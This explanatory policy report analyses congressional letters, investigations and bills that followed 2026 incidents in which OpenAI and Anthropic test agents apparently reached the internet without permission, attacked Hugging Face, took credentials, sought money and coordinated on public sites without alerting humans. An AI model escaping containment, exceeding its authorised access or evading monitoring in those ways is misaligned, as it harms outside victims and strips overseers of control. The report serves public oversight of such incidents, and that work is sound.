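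These reasons do not justify withholding everything. The task prompt from OpenAI's test should be among the easiest documents to release, because ExploitGym is a published benchmark and the outside investigators have already described the instructions. Anthropic has a better reason to withhold at least one of its prompts. The fictional target in the Opus 4.7 incident had the same name as the real victim's domain, so publishing the prompt unredacted could identify the company.

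### Casar's objection to supervised access

OpenAI had let outsiders see some of its records, but Casar did not accept this as a substitute for public release. "Providing hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access is not public release," he wrote. He added that the investigators had not seen all of the models' output and could not rule out errors in their AI-assisted analysis. Their period also began long after the first message board appeared in May and ended on 13 July, before agents took over part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

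Blumenthal pressed the same point a week later. Citing The New York Times, he wrote that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit. He asked Altman whether the investigators had received "unrestricted access to the orchestration and prompt logs" for the whole operation. The logs would show how OpenAI's software launched and coordinated the agents and what instructions it gave them.

Casar is right that supervised access differs from publication, because nobody else can repeat the investigators' analysis and OpenAI decided which weeks they could examine. But his letter understates what they achieved. After calling them "hand-picked", he used their findings in the next paragraph to show that the incident was larger than OpenAI had first suggested, and noted that not one agent had alerted a human. His argument would have been much weaker without their work.

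Publication would not have produced those findings quickly either, because few volunteers could have paid for the AI agents that the investigators used to read the transcripts. But outside researchers later found agents' messages on public websites without OpenAI's help, so some would surely have worked through published logs. The two kinds of access complement each other, since investigators under a confidentiality agreement can see material too sensitive to publish, and a redacted public release lets others check at least part of their work.

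On 4 August, a group of state attorneys general (2026) asked OpenAI to keep "all materials relating in any way" to the Hugging Face intrusion. The House Democrats who signed the August letters had not made this more modest request. Preserving records does not make them public, but it keeps them available for a later investigation or court case.

Even complete logs may reveal less about newer models. Blumenthal wrote that OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra, which it launched on 3 September, as "less monitorable". He also cited safety researchers who warned that technical changes in Astra could make this kind of investigation harder. If a model does more of its reasoning without writing it down, its transcripts will contain less evidence of why it acted.

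### Nine matters left open by OpenAI

Casar named nine matters that OpenAI had not answered and indicated there were others. The table matches each to his office's numbering in the August letter. The last column gives an assessment of his complaint as of 2 September.

| Matter | Question | Present status | Was the complaint fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often models reached the internet without permission | 4 | Several episodes public, but no count | Yes on the count, less so on the description |
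| Monitoring systems disconnected in earlier tests | 8d | No confirmation or denial | Yes |
| The models' Preparedness Framework ratings | 11 | No ratings for the July models | Yes |
| Actions outside authorised limits in the past year, and how many OpenAI disclosed | 13, 13a | More cases public, but no total | Yes |
| Information shared with law enforcement or government | 21b | No agency named in the reply | Yes |
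| Task prompt and scoring incentives | 12d | Descriptions public, but no original text | Partly |
| Whether OpenAI had found every unauthorised action | 18b | More activity has come to light since | Yes |
| What happened to the credentials and data the models took | 1h | Partial account only | Mostly |
| A guarantee, and a decision on self-improving AI | 7 | No guarantee or direct answer | Yes on the silence, but the guarantee was unrealistic |

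The complaints about questions 8d, 11 and 21b are the strongest. OpenAI could have answered all three briefly without revealing a victim's data or a method of attack. Question 21b needed only a yes or no and perhaps the name of an agency. OpenAI may have had legal reasons not to answer, particularly about its safety ratings, but it could have told the signers so.

Casar overstated his complaint about question 4. He wrote that OpenAI had acknowledged earlier activity in May and June but had declined "to describe or count" it. OpenAI had described several of those episodes in its technical report five days before the reply, and Casar used dates from that period elsewhere in his letter. He was right that OpenAI had not given a number.

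Casar conceded that the published reports described the task prompt but complained that they did not reproduce it. The signers had asked OpenAI to "provide in detail, the task prompt and scoring incentives". They allowed OpenAI to substitute a description only for the reasoning traces, so the wording supports Casar's complaint. However, the published reports already disclosed the prompt's most important rule.

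OpenAI could have given a short, truthful and useful answer to question 18b by telling the signers that it had not yet identified every unauthorised action and explaining what remained to be checked. METR had listed "whether this was part of a broader pattern" among the things it did not know. Two days after Casar's follow-up, researchers revealed the agents' messages on the German wiki.

OpenAI's silence about a guarantee is easier to understand, because an honest company would have had to refuse to give one. But OpenAI could have said that it refused, and explained what level of risk it considered acceptable and whether it would continue work on self-improving AI at that level.

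The nine matters come from nine of the 23 numbered questions. OpenAI had disclosed much more on some of the others, including most of the timeline and the identity of the main models. "Insufficient" is therefore a fair description of the reply as a whole, but it gives little sense of how much OpenAI had disclosed by then.

Casar's list may also have been too lenient in leaving out question 6, which asked whether anyone had warned OpenAI. In October, he and other House Democrats, citing The New York Times, wrote that two employees had told executives months before the breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). The House Democrats added that OpenAI's August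 reply had not mentioned the warnings.

If the employees' account is accurate, OpenAI left out one of the most relevant facts the signers had asked for. The failure would also be harder to blame on information not reaching the right people. OpenAI says that staff saw warning signs, but that the leaders responsible for incident response did not learn how significant they were. The employees say, in effect, that executives heard about the weakness in monitoring and accepted it to save time.

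### What Anthropic had not answered

Casar told Anthropic that it had failed to fully answer "a majority of the questions", an accusation he did not make against OpenAI. The matters he listed come from eight of the 17 numbered questions in his August letter. He separately discussed question 16, on the evidence for Anthropic's explanation, which is also in the table. Including it brings the total to nine, a narrow majority.

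| Matter | Question | Present status | Was the complaint fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions outside authorised limits in the past year, and whether Anthropic disclosed them | 10, 10a | More cases public, but no total | Yes |
| Internal systems a compromised model could reach | 10b | No list public | Partly, since a full list would help attackers |
| What the 141,006 runs covered, and whether they contained the only incidents | 13b, partly new | Fourth incident and wider search disclosed | Yes |
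| Earlier warnings | 4 | Still open | Yes |
| Task prompts and reasoning traces | 9c | Detailed analysis published on 9 September | Yes, but the analysis was under way |
| Attempts to get money | 15 | Methods described on 9 September, but not fully how close they came | Yes |
| Rules for escalating and reporting incidents | 14 | No full explanation | Yes |
| What Anthropic still did not know | 17 | Several uncertainties set out on 9 September | Yes, but the analysis was under way |
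| A guarantee, and a decision on self-improving AI | 7 | Call for coordinated pacing, but no guarantee | Yes on the silence, but the guarantee was unrealistic |
| Evidence beyond the models' own reasoning | 16 | Experimental results published on 9 September | Yes, but the analysis was under way |

Casar's follow-up differed from the August letter on two of these matters. The signers had asked which systems, if compromised, could affect the training or testing of a future model. Casar now asked the broader question of which systems "a compromised model could reach". He also said Anthropic had failed to answer a question about the scope of the 141,006 runs, although the signers had not asked in August which period, models or types of evaluation those runs covered.

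The question about scope was still a good one. If Anthropic had listed exactly which evaluations its first search covered, someone might have noticed the gap that caused the search to miss the fourth incident.

Anthropic's record of answering Casar improved considerably with its 9 September assessment, which addressed much of what he had asked about the models' behaviour. The assessment did not do the same for his questions about the company's own conduct, such as who had warned it and how it decides whom to tell about an incident. Anthropic had less excuse for leaving those answers out on 24 August, because they did not depend on lengthy experiments.

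Casar nevertheless used the same sentence in both letters to accuse each company of not treating the incidents "with the seriousness required". That was fair given the missing logs and counts, but it ignored that Anthropic's explanation was incomplete partly because its research was unfinished, while several of the gaps in OpenAI's reply concerned facts it could have looked up.

### The new questions to Anthropic

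Casar asked OpenAI to finish answering the August letter and to publish its future findings, but did not send it a new list of questions. He asked Anthropic for more, using OpenAI's August disclosures as a standard.

Casar presented one request, about unexpected network traffic in the test environments, as a repeat of question 4. But question 4 was about warnings, and the request is closer to question 6, which was about Irregular's failure to detect the incidents.

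OpenAI had locked away its own prototype, and Casar asked what Anthropic had done with its internal research model, whose incident he dated to June. He also asked whether Anthropic would put comparable training runs or deployments on hold until METR completed its review.

Part of the answer is that Anthropic must have kept the internal model available for research, because it re-ran the model in its September experiments. Keeping it available made useful experiments possible, though it may sound less cautious than OpenAI's approach.

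Finally, Casar asked Anthropic to commit to a date for a report as detailed as OpenAI's, with a complete timeline, the results of its experiments and METR's full findings. Anthropic published the experimental results a week later. Its assessment is the company's analysis of its own models, so it does not meet the request for METR's findings.

### After 15 September

There is no sign that either company sent Casar the full answers he wanted by the deadline. His office's *Press Releases* list runs to 15 October and includes no further reply. A company could have replied privately, but his office had publicised the August replies within days, and he would have had good reason to announce a more complete one. When he and his colleagues criticised OpenAI's answers again in October, they cited the reply of 31 August.

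Both companies continued to disclose information on their own schedules. Anthropic published its assessment six days before the deadline, and OpenAI revealed more incidents in September and October. Readers can learn a lot from these publications, but the companies chose the subjects and did not say which of the signers' questions they would leave unanswered.

On 23 September, Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development until the federal government had rigorous testing and oversight in place.

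On 29 October, Casar led 19 other House Democrats in sending Altman a new letter. They asked 11 groups of questions, with answers due by 13 November. Constantin reported that the letter was a response to OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

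OpenAI said it had dismissed the three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. The researchers said they had never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. The House Democrats asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason for dismissal. They also asked the company to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information.

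The dismissals strengthen Casar's earlier objection to supervised access, whoever is right about the rules. An outside investigator relies on employees to explain what the records mean and to mention records the company has not offered. Employees who fear for their jobs are less likely to do either. Published logs would give outsiders some evidence that does not depend on employees' willingness to talk.

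By then, according to the letter, OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The House Democrats asked Altman to keep that pause in place until independent oversight existed. In August, the signers had asked him to explain an earlier pause.

OpenAI said the same day that, in a replay of the Hugging Face incident, its new monitors had flagged the breach more than 30 hours in advance. The result supports OpenAI's case that its monitoring has improved since July, but it does not address the two employees' reported complaint that executives had known the old monitoring was inadequate and had continued testing.

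## What the letters could compel and what other investigators did

OpenAI and Anthropic could have ignored the August letters without breaking any law. Both sent incomplete replies, and Casar had no way to force fuller ones. The power to investigate belongs to the House and the Senate, which delegate it to committees chaired by members of the majority party.

### What members of the minority can demand

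According to *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024), a summary by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, members who do not chair a committee cannot open an official investigation, call an official hearing or issue a subpoena (a legal order to testify or hand over documents). They can only ask for voluntary cooperation. Twenty-nine members acting without a committee have no more legal power than one. The Justice Department takes the same view of members' requests to federal agencies, which can choose whether to answer.

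Minority members of a committee can call a limited number of their own witnesses at a hearing and question each witness for up to five minutes. Rapallo (2026) also lists a right to move for a subpoena. Casar could have made such a motion on the Oversight Committee, where he sits, but the Republican majority could have voted it down.

| Tool | Who can use it | Must the company comply? | Penalty for a deliberately false answer |
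|---|---|---|---|
| Letter from members | Any member | No | Probably none under the federal false-statements law |
| Committee request | A committee, usually through its chair | No | A fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both |
| Committee subpoena | In the House, usually the chair alone | Yes, unless it has a valid legal excuse | The same |
| Testimony under oath | A committee, at a hearing or deposition | Only if the committee has issued a subpoena | The same, and possible prosecution for perjury |

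Committees usually begin with a request because it is quicker, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026). In November 2025, for example, Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, asked Amodei to testify about Chinese state-sponsored hackers who had used Anthropic's technology. The Washington Examiner's *House committee invites Anthropic CEO to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025) describes this as an invitation, so Amodei was free to decline. But a chair, unlike Casar, can follow a refusal with a subpoena.

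Committees can also take depositions, which are private interviews under oath that committee lawyers can conduct without any member present. Depositions would suit this case better than the public hearings Casar wanted, because Altman may not know why on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June. The people who made that decision could explain it, and they might speak more openly in private.

### Whether a false reply would have been a crime

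Section 1001 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to knowingly make a materially false statement to the government. The *False Statements Accountability Act of 1996* limited how this applies to Congress's own work. There, the law covers administrative matters, such as payment claims and documents that people must file with Congress. It also covers an "investigation or review" under the authority of a "committee, subcommittee, commission or office of the Congress", if it follows House or Senate rules.

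The companies' replies do not seem to fit either category, because no law required them and no committee had authorised Casar's questions. A prosecutor could argue that a member's office is an "office of the Congress", but that argument looks weak because House rules do not let an individual member open an official investigation.

The law's history supports the same conclusion. In its report on the bill, *Government Accountability Act of 1996* (1996), the House Judiciary Committee explained that it did not want to discourage people from giving Congress information, for instance in ordinary letters from constituents. The bill's wording changed before it became law, so the report is a better guide to the purpose of the limit than to exactly where it falls.

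Casar complained mainly about what the companies had left out. A committee would have had a better remedy for that too, because it could have demanded the missing documents.

### The letter to Speaker Johnson

On the day the signers wrote to the companies, Casar and Delia Ramirez led a separate letter to Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House. Nineteen members signed it, including Casar and Ramirez. Matsui did not sign it, and neither did any of the seven members who had signed only the letter to OpenAI.

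The members asked Johnson to immediately schedule open hearings where the chief executives of the largest American AI companies would testify under oath. They also wanted to hear from independent experts. Casar and his colleagues also raised the risk that AI will put millions of Americans out of work. Adding that subject may have broadened support for a hearing, but it would have left less time to discuss the break-ins. With five minutes per witness, a member could hardly get through a few of the 23 questions to OpenAI, let alone follow up on evasive answers.

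The members also described the incidents less carefully than the signers of the letter to Anthropic had. They wrote that Anthropic's models had "left the testing environment", without mentioning the open connection. Rep. Greg Casar's office went further in its press release, saying that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all "escaped test environments".

Committee chairs can call hearings as well as Speaker Johnson, as Garbarino's invitation to Amodei shows. The headline of *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) incorrectly stated that only Johnson could bring the executives in. Johnson can still put pressure on the chairs, and the members asked him to work with the relevant committees.

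No such hearing appears to have taken place by early December 2026, whether or not Johnson replied. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators on 16 September, where a researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face attack was due to speak, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. Senators could learn a lot from such a briefing, but no executive would testify under oath.

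### Other inquiries into OpenAI

Several other officials pursued OpenAI over the same attack, with very different powers.

| Who | What they wanted from OpenAI | Deadline | What they could force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representatives Ogles and Ramirez | A briefing | As soon as possible | Nothing by letter, but a subpoena could follow |
| Senator Hawley | Answers to 16 questions, and internal records | 1 October | Nothing by letter, but a subpoena could follow |
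| Senator Blumenthal | Answers to seven questions | 24 September | Nothing |
| Senator Van Hollen | Access to safety information for federal cybersecurity agencies | Immediately | Nothing |
| Fifteen states | Preservation of evidence | None reported | Little by letter, but destroying records could hurt OpenAI in court |
| Forty-two attorneys general | Information for a broader investigation | None reported | Documents and testimony, if they use their states' investigative powers |
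| California | A court judgment | Set by the court | Documents and sworn testimony before trial |

Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who chairs the House cybersecurity subcommittee, and Ramirez, its senior Democrat, wrote to Altman on 31 July, ten days before Casar and Matsui did. They wanted to know how the models got around safeguards and why OpenAI had not noticed sooner, according to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). House Democrats asked the same questions in greater detail in August.

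In their letter, released by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), the two also noted that safeguards against misuse can stop defenders from using AI models to investigate an attack, a problem missing from the August questions. This had happened to Hugging Face's staff when they tried to analyse their logs.

Their request was less detailed than the August letters but had more authority, because it came from a subcommittee's chair. If OpenAI staff briefed the subcommittee as part of an official review, section 1001 would probably apply to what they said, but the public would not necessarily learn any of it.

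Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, opened his investigation in the second week of September. Ogles, also a Republican, had written to OpenAI almost six weeks earlier, although The Next Web treated Hawley's investigation as the start of bipartisan pressure.

Hawley asked for detailed internal communications and the reasoning behind decisions by OpenAI's leaders, according to CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*. The House Democrats had not clearly requested these. Messages between staff are more likely than technical logs to show who decided to keep testing after the warnings in May and June, and why. Hawley also repeated Casar's complaint that the outside investigators had seen too little. He ended by asking who is liable when an AI goes rogue, a question the House Democrats had not put so directly.

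Hawley may not be able to force an answer on his own. He chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, which Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* places under the Senate's Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. The chairs of that full committee and of its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations can issue subpoenas without the senior Democrat's consent. The Congressional Research Service names no other Senate chairs who can. Hawley would therefore probably need the consent of his subcommittee's senior Democrat or help from the full committee's chair.

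Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to Altman in his own name, so his letter had no more legal force than Casar's. He first asked OpenAI to list and describe every case in which its agents had escaped containment and done something unauthorised, which largely repeated the House Democrats' questions about earlier incidents. He also asked for every website the agents had used to coordinate, and when OpenAI first knew about them (Office of Sen. Blumenthal, 2026). Researchers had suggested that the company knew about the German wiki by June.

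Blumenthal's most useful new question was about the Safety and Security Committee, which advises OpenAI's board on critical decisions. He asked when it had learned of the breaches and whether OpenAI had rejected any of its recommendations. The August letter had asked about internal escalation in general, but not about this committee. An answer would show whether the warnings stopped at the executives or reached the people who supervise them.

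On 10 September, Chris Van Hollen, another Democrat, asked for federal cybersecurity agencies to be able to assess the risks of OpenAI's models themselves, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Government testers might find the next problem before an outside company does, though their assessments would not explain the July attack.

OpenAI responded to Hawley and Van Hollen in the press with a short statement pointing to its August report. It does not appear to have published a fuller reply to Hawley, and the complete list that Blumenthal requested has not been made public either. The August letters from the House Democrats drew more of a public response than these later inquiries, even though no subpoena backed Casar's requests.

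### The states and the courts

State attorneys general can act without Congress. They can usually demand documents under their states' consumer protection laws and sue if they think a company has broken the law. The 15 states that told OpenAI to keep its evidence did so to ensure it would still exist if they demanded it.

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. If the case survives any early attempt to dismiss it, the state will be able to question OpenAI's employees under oath and demand documents, including the logs, the original task prompt and the staff messages about the June alert. A judge can punish a company that refuses.

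The public may still learn little from a court case, because a judge may keep sensitive records confidential and a settlement can end the case early. California also has to concentrate on what it needs to prove, so it has little reason to pursue every question in the August letters. Its lawsuit against OpenAI will not produce Anthropic's records.

### The bills in Congress

Two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, Democrat Ted Lieu of California and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require the companies behind the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use that ability after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE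 BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).

Under the bill, companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident. A company without a working kill switch could pay up to $2 million a day, and one that defied an emergency order could pay up to $20 million a day. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

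The bill might not have applied to the attack that preceded it. It covers systems that a company offers to others, and OpenAI never offered the research prototype to anyone. A covered incident must also happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). All the summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British institute began in tests. The government could argue that an attack on a real company is no longer part of a test, but Congress could settle the question by changing the wording.

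The financial thresholds may leave another gap. The bill covers a system only if training it used more than $100 million of computing and a company that provides it to others took in at least $500 million from it in the previous year. If each new model counts as a separate system, even a very powerful one might fall outside the law for its first year.

Supporters say the bill fills a gap in existing law. In Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI says that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models. OpenAI's experience on 19 July supports this, since it needed five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. But a kill switch is useful only if someone decides to use it. OpenAI could have stopped the run on 27 June but did not, and the government could not have ordered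 it to without knowing about the alert.

Critics worry about giving the government this power. Charles (2026) warned in the headline of *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* that officials could shut down AI technology "on a whim". That exaggerates, because the bill describes emergencies such as a loss of control and requires the Homeland Security secretary to consult the other officials. However, the secretary would not need their agreement.

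In June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards of one of them. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the restrictions later that month. In practice, the government could already take a model offline by using export controls designed for other purposes. Supporters of the bill can argue that a clear emergency procedure would be better, while opponents can point out that an order aimed at some users cut off all of them.

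On the day Lieu introduced his bill, six House members from both parties proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department would accredit the auditors and create a new position to oversee AI security. The proposal is probably the FRONTIER Act, led by Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts.

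Congress might want such audits because OpenAI chose which weeks METR and Redwood Research could examine and could redact their report. A legal duty could take those choices away from the company. Blumenthal made the same case for his own bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. But hiring an outside firm doesn't guarantee safety, since Irregular was one and its test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Auditors would need to inspect the systems a company uses to train and test its models, as well as the models themselves.

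The main dispute over the FRONTIER Act concerns state law. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in areas including audits and incident reporting. This could block OpenAI's proposed extension of California's safety law. Companies would have one set of rules, but states could not act if the federal rules were too weak. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would let states keep stricter laws, but she had not released bill text by the end of the month. Lieu, who also wants federal rules to be a minimum, is drafting a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure.

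Before OpenAI's admission, Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, had proposed that companies submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency for testing before release. This would cover commercial models but miss a prototype that a company never planned to release.

The bill that Casar introduced with Sanders to pause advanced AI development goes much further. Sanders argued that companies should not make their systems more powerful while their leaders admit they do not fully understand them. Moran took nearly the opposite position when he supported the kill switch, saying that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should".

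Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill in the lame-duck session, the weeks before newly elected members take their seats. If it hasn't passed by then, it will expire and have to be reintroduced. In 2024, a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI, including on safeguards, but Congress did little in response.

### What the White House and the companies wanted

In the White House's first response to the attack, an official told Reuters on 23 July that Michael Kratsios, President Donald Trump's technology adviser, had received a briefing and was monitoring the situation. The statement left open whether the administration would support a shutdown power or compulsory audits. Trump had earlier issued an executive order to restrict state regulation of AI, and Congress had not yet agreed on federal rules.

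On 9 September, OpenAI urged Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules, including a requirement that companies give written notice when a model gets around security controls. Such a requirement would cover more incidents than California's law, which requires a report only when the harm or danger is much greater. The rule might have forced OpenAI to report the unauthorised internet access in May, if it treated what one team had seen as something the company knew.

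Anthropic's August call for a coordinated slowdown was broader, because it covered how fast companies develop AI as well as what they must report. Neither proposal would have helped the signers get the answers they were missing about the past year.

### Who can issue subpoenas from January 2027

Democrats won back the House in November after four years in the minority, according to CBS News' *Democrats retake House majority after 4 years* (2026). PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026) reported that by 22 November they had won at least 258 of the 435 seats, their largest majority since 1992.

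Democrats will chair the House committees from January 2027. Under current rules, most chairs can issue a subpoena on their own, usually after notifying or consulting the senior member of the other party. The committees will adopt their rules again in the new Congress, but Democrats will have the votes to keep this power.

Leading the Progressive Caucus does not give Casar the power to issue subpoenas, and chairing the House Democratic Caucus will not give it to Lieu. Matsui and Ramirez are better placed because each is the senior Democrat on a relevant subcommittee. If they become subcommittee chairs, they could hold hearings on the incidents, but they might still need the chair of the full committee to issue a subpoena.

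The August letters will not automatically become legal demands when the new House convenes in January. A committee would have to open its own investigation, on a subject within its jurisdiction and for a legitimate legislative purpose. The bills on shutdown powers and audits should make that purpose easy to show. Most committees have had the authority to take depositions since 2025, but the new House would have to renew it. The Oversight Committee, on which Casar sits, has that authority under the House's standing rules.

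The companies' best argument for withholding their logs is that publication could harm the victims. A committee could also address that concern by receiving the logs in a closed session, and it would then normally need a majority vote to release them.

It could also subpoena other organisations in the United States, such as Hugging Face, but not the British institute. If it demanded OpenAI's records from an outside investigator such as METR, OpenAI could sue to stop the investigator from handing them over. Courts are more willing to hear that kind of challenge than one from a company that was itself subpoenaed, which generally has to refuse first and defend its refusal later.

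If OpenAI or Anthropic refused, the House could seek a criminal prosecution for contempt of Congress, but Trump's Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute. The House could instead sue, with approval from a group that acts for it in court. A law expressly allows the Senate to bring such lawsuits, but the House has no equivalent, and the federal appeals court in Washington has left open whether it needs one. A committee and a company would both have reason to negotiate first, especially as the committee's members may later write rules for the company.
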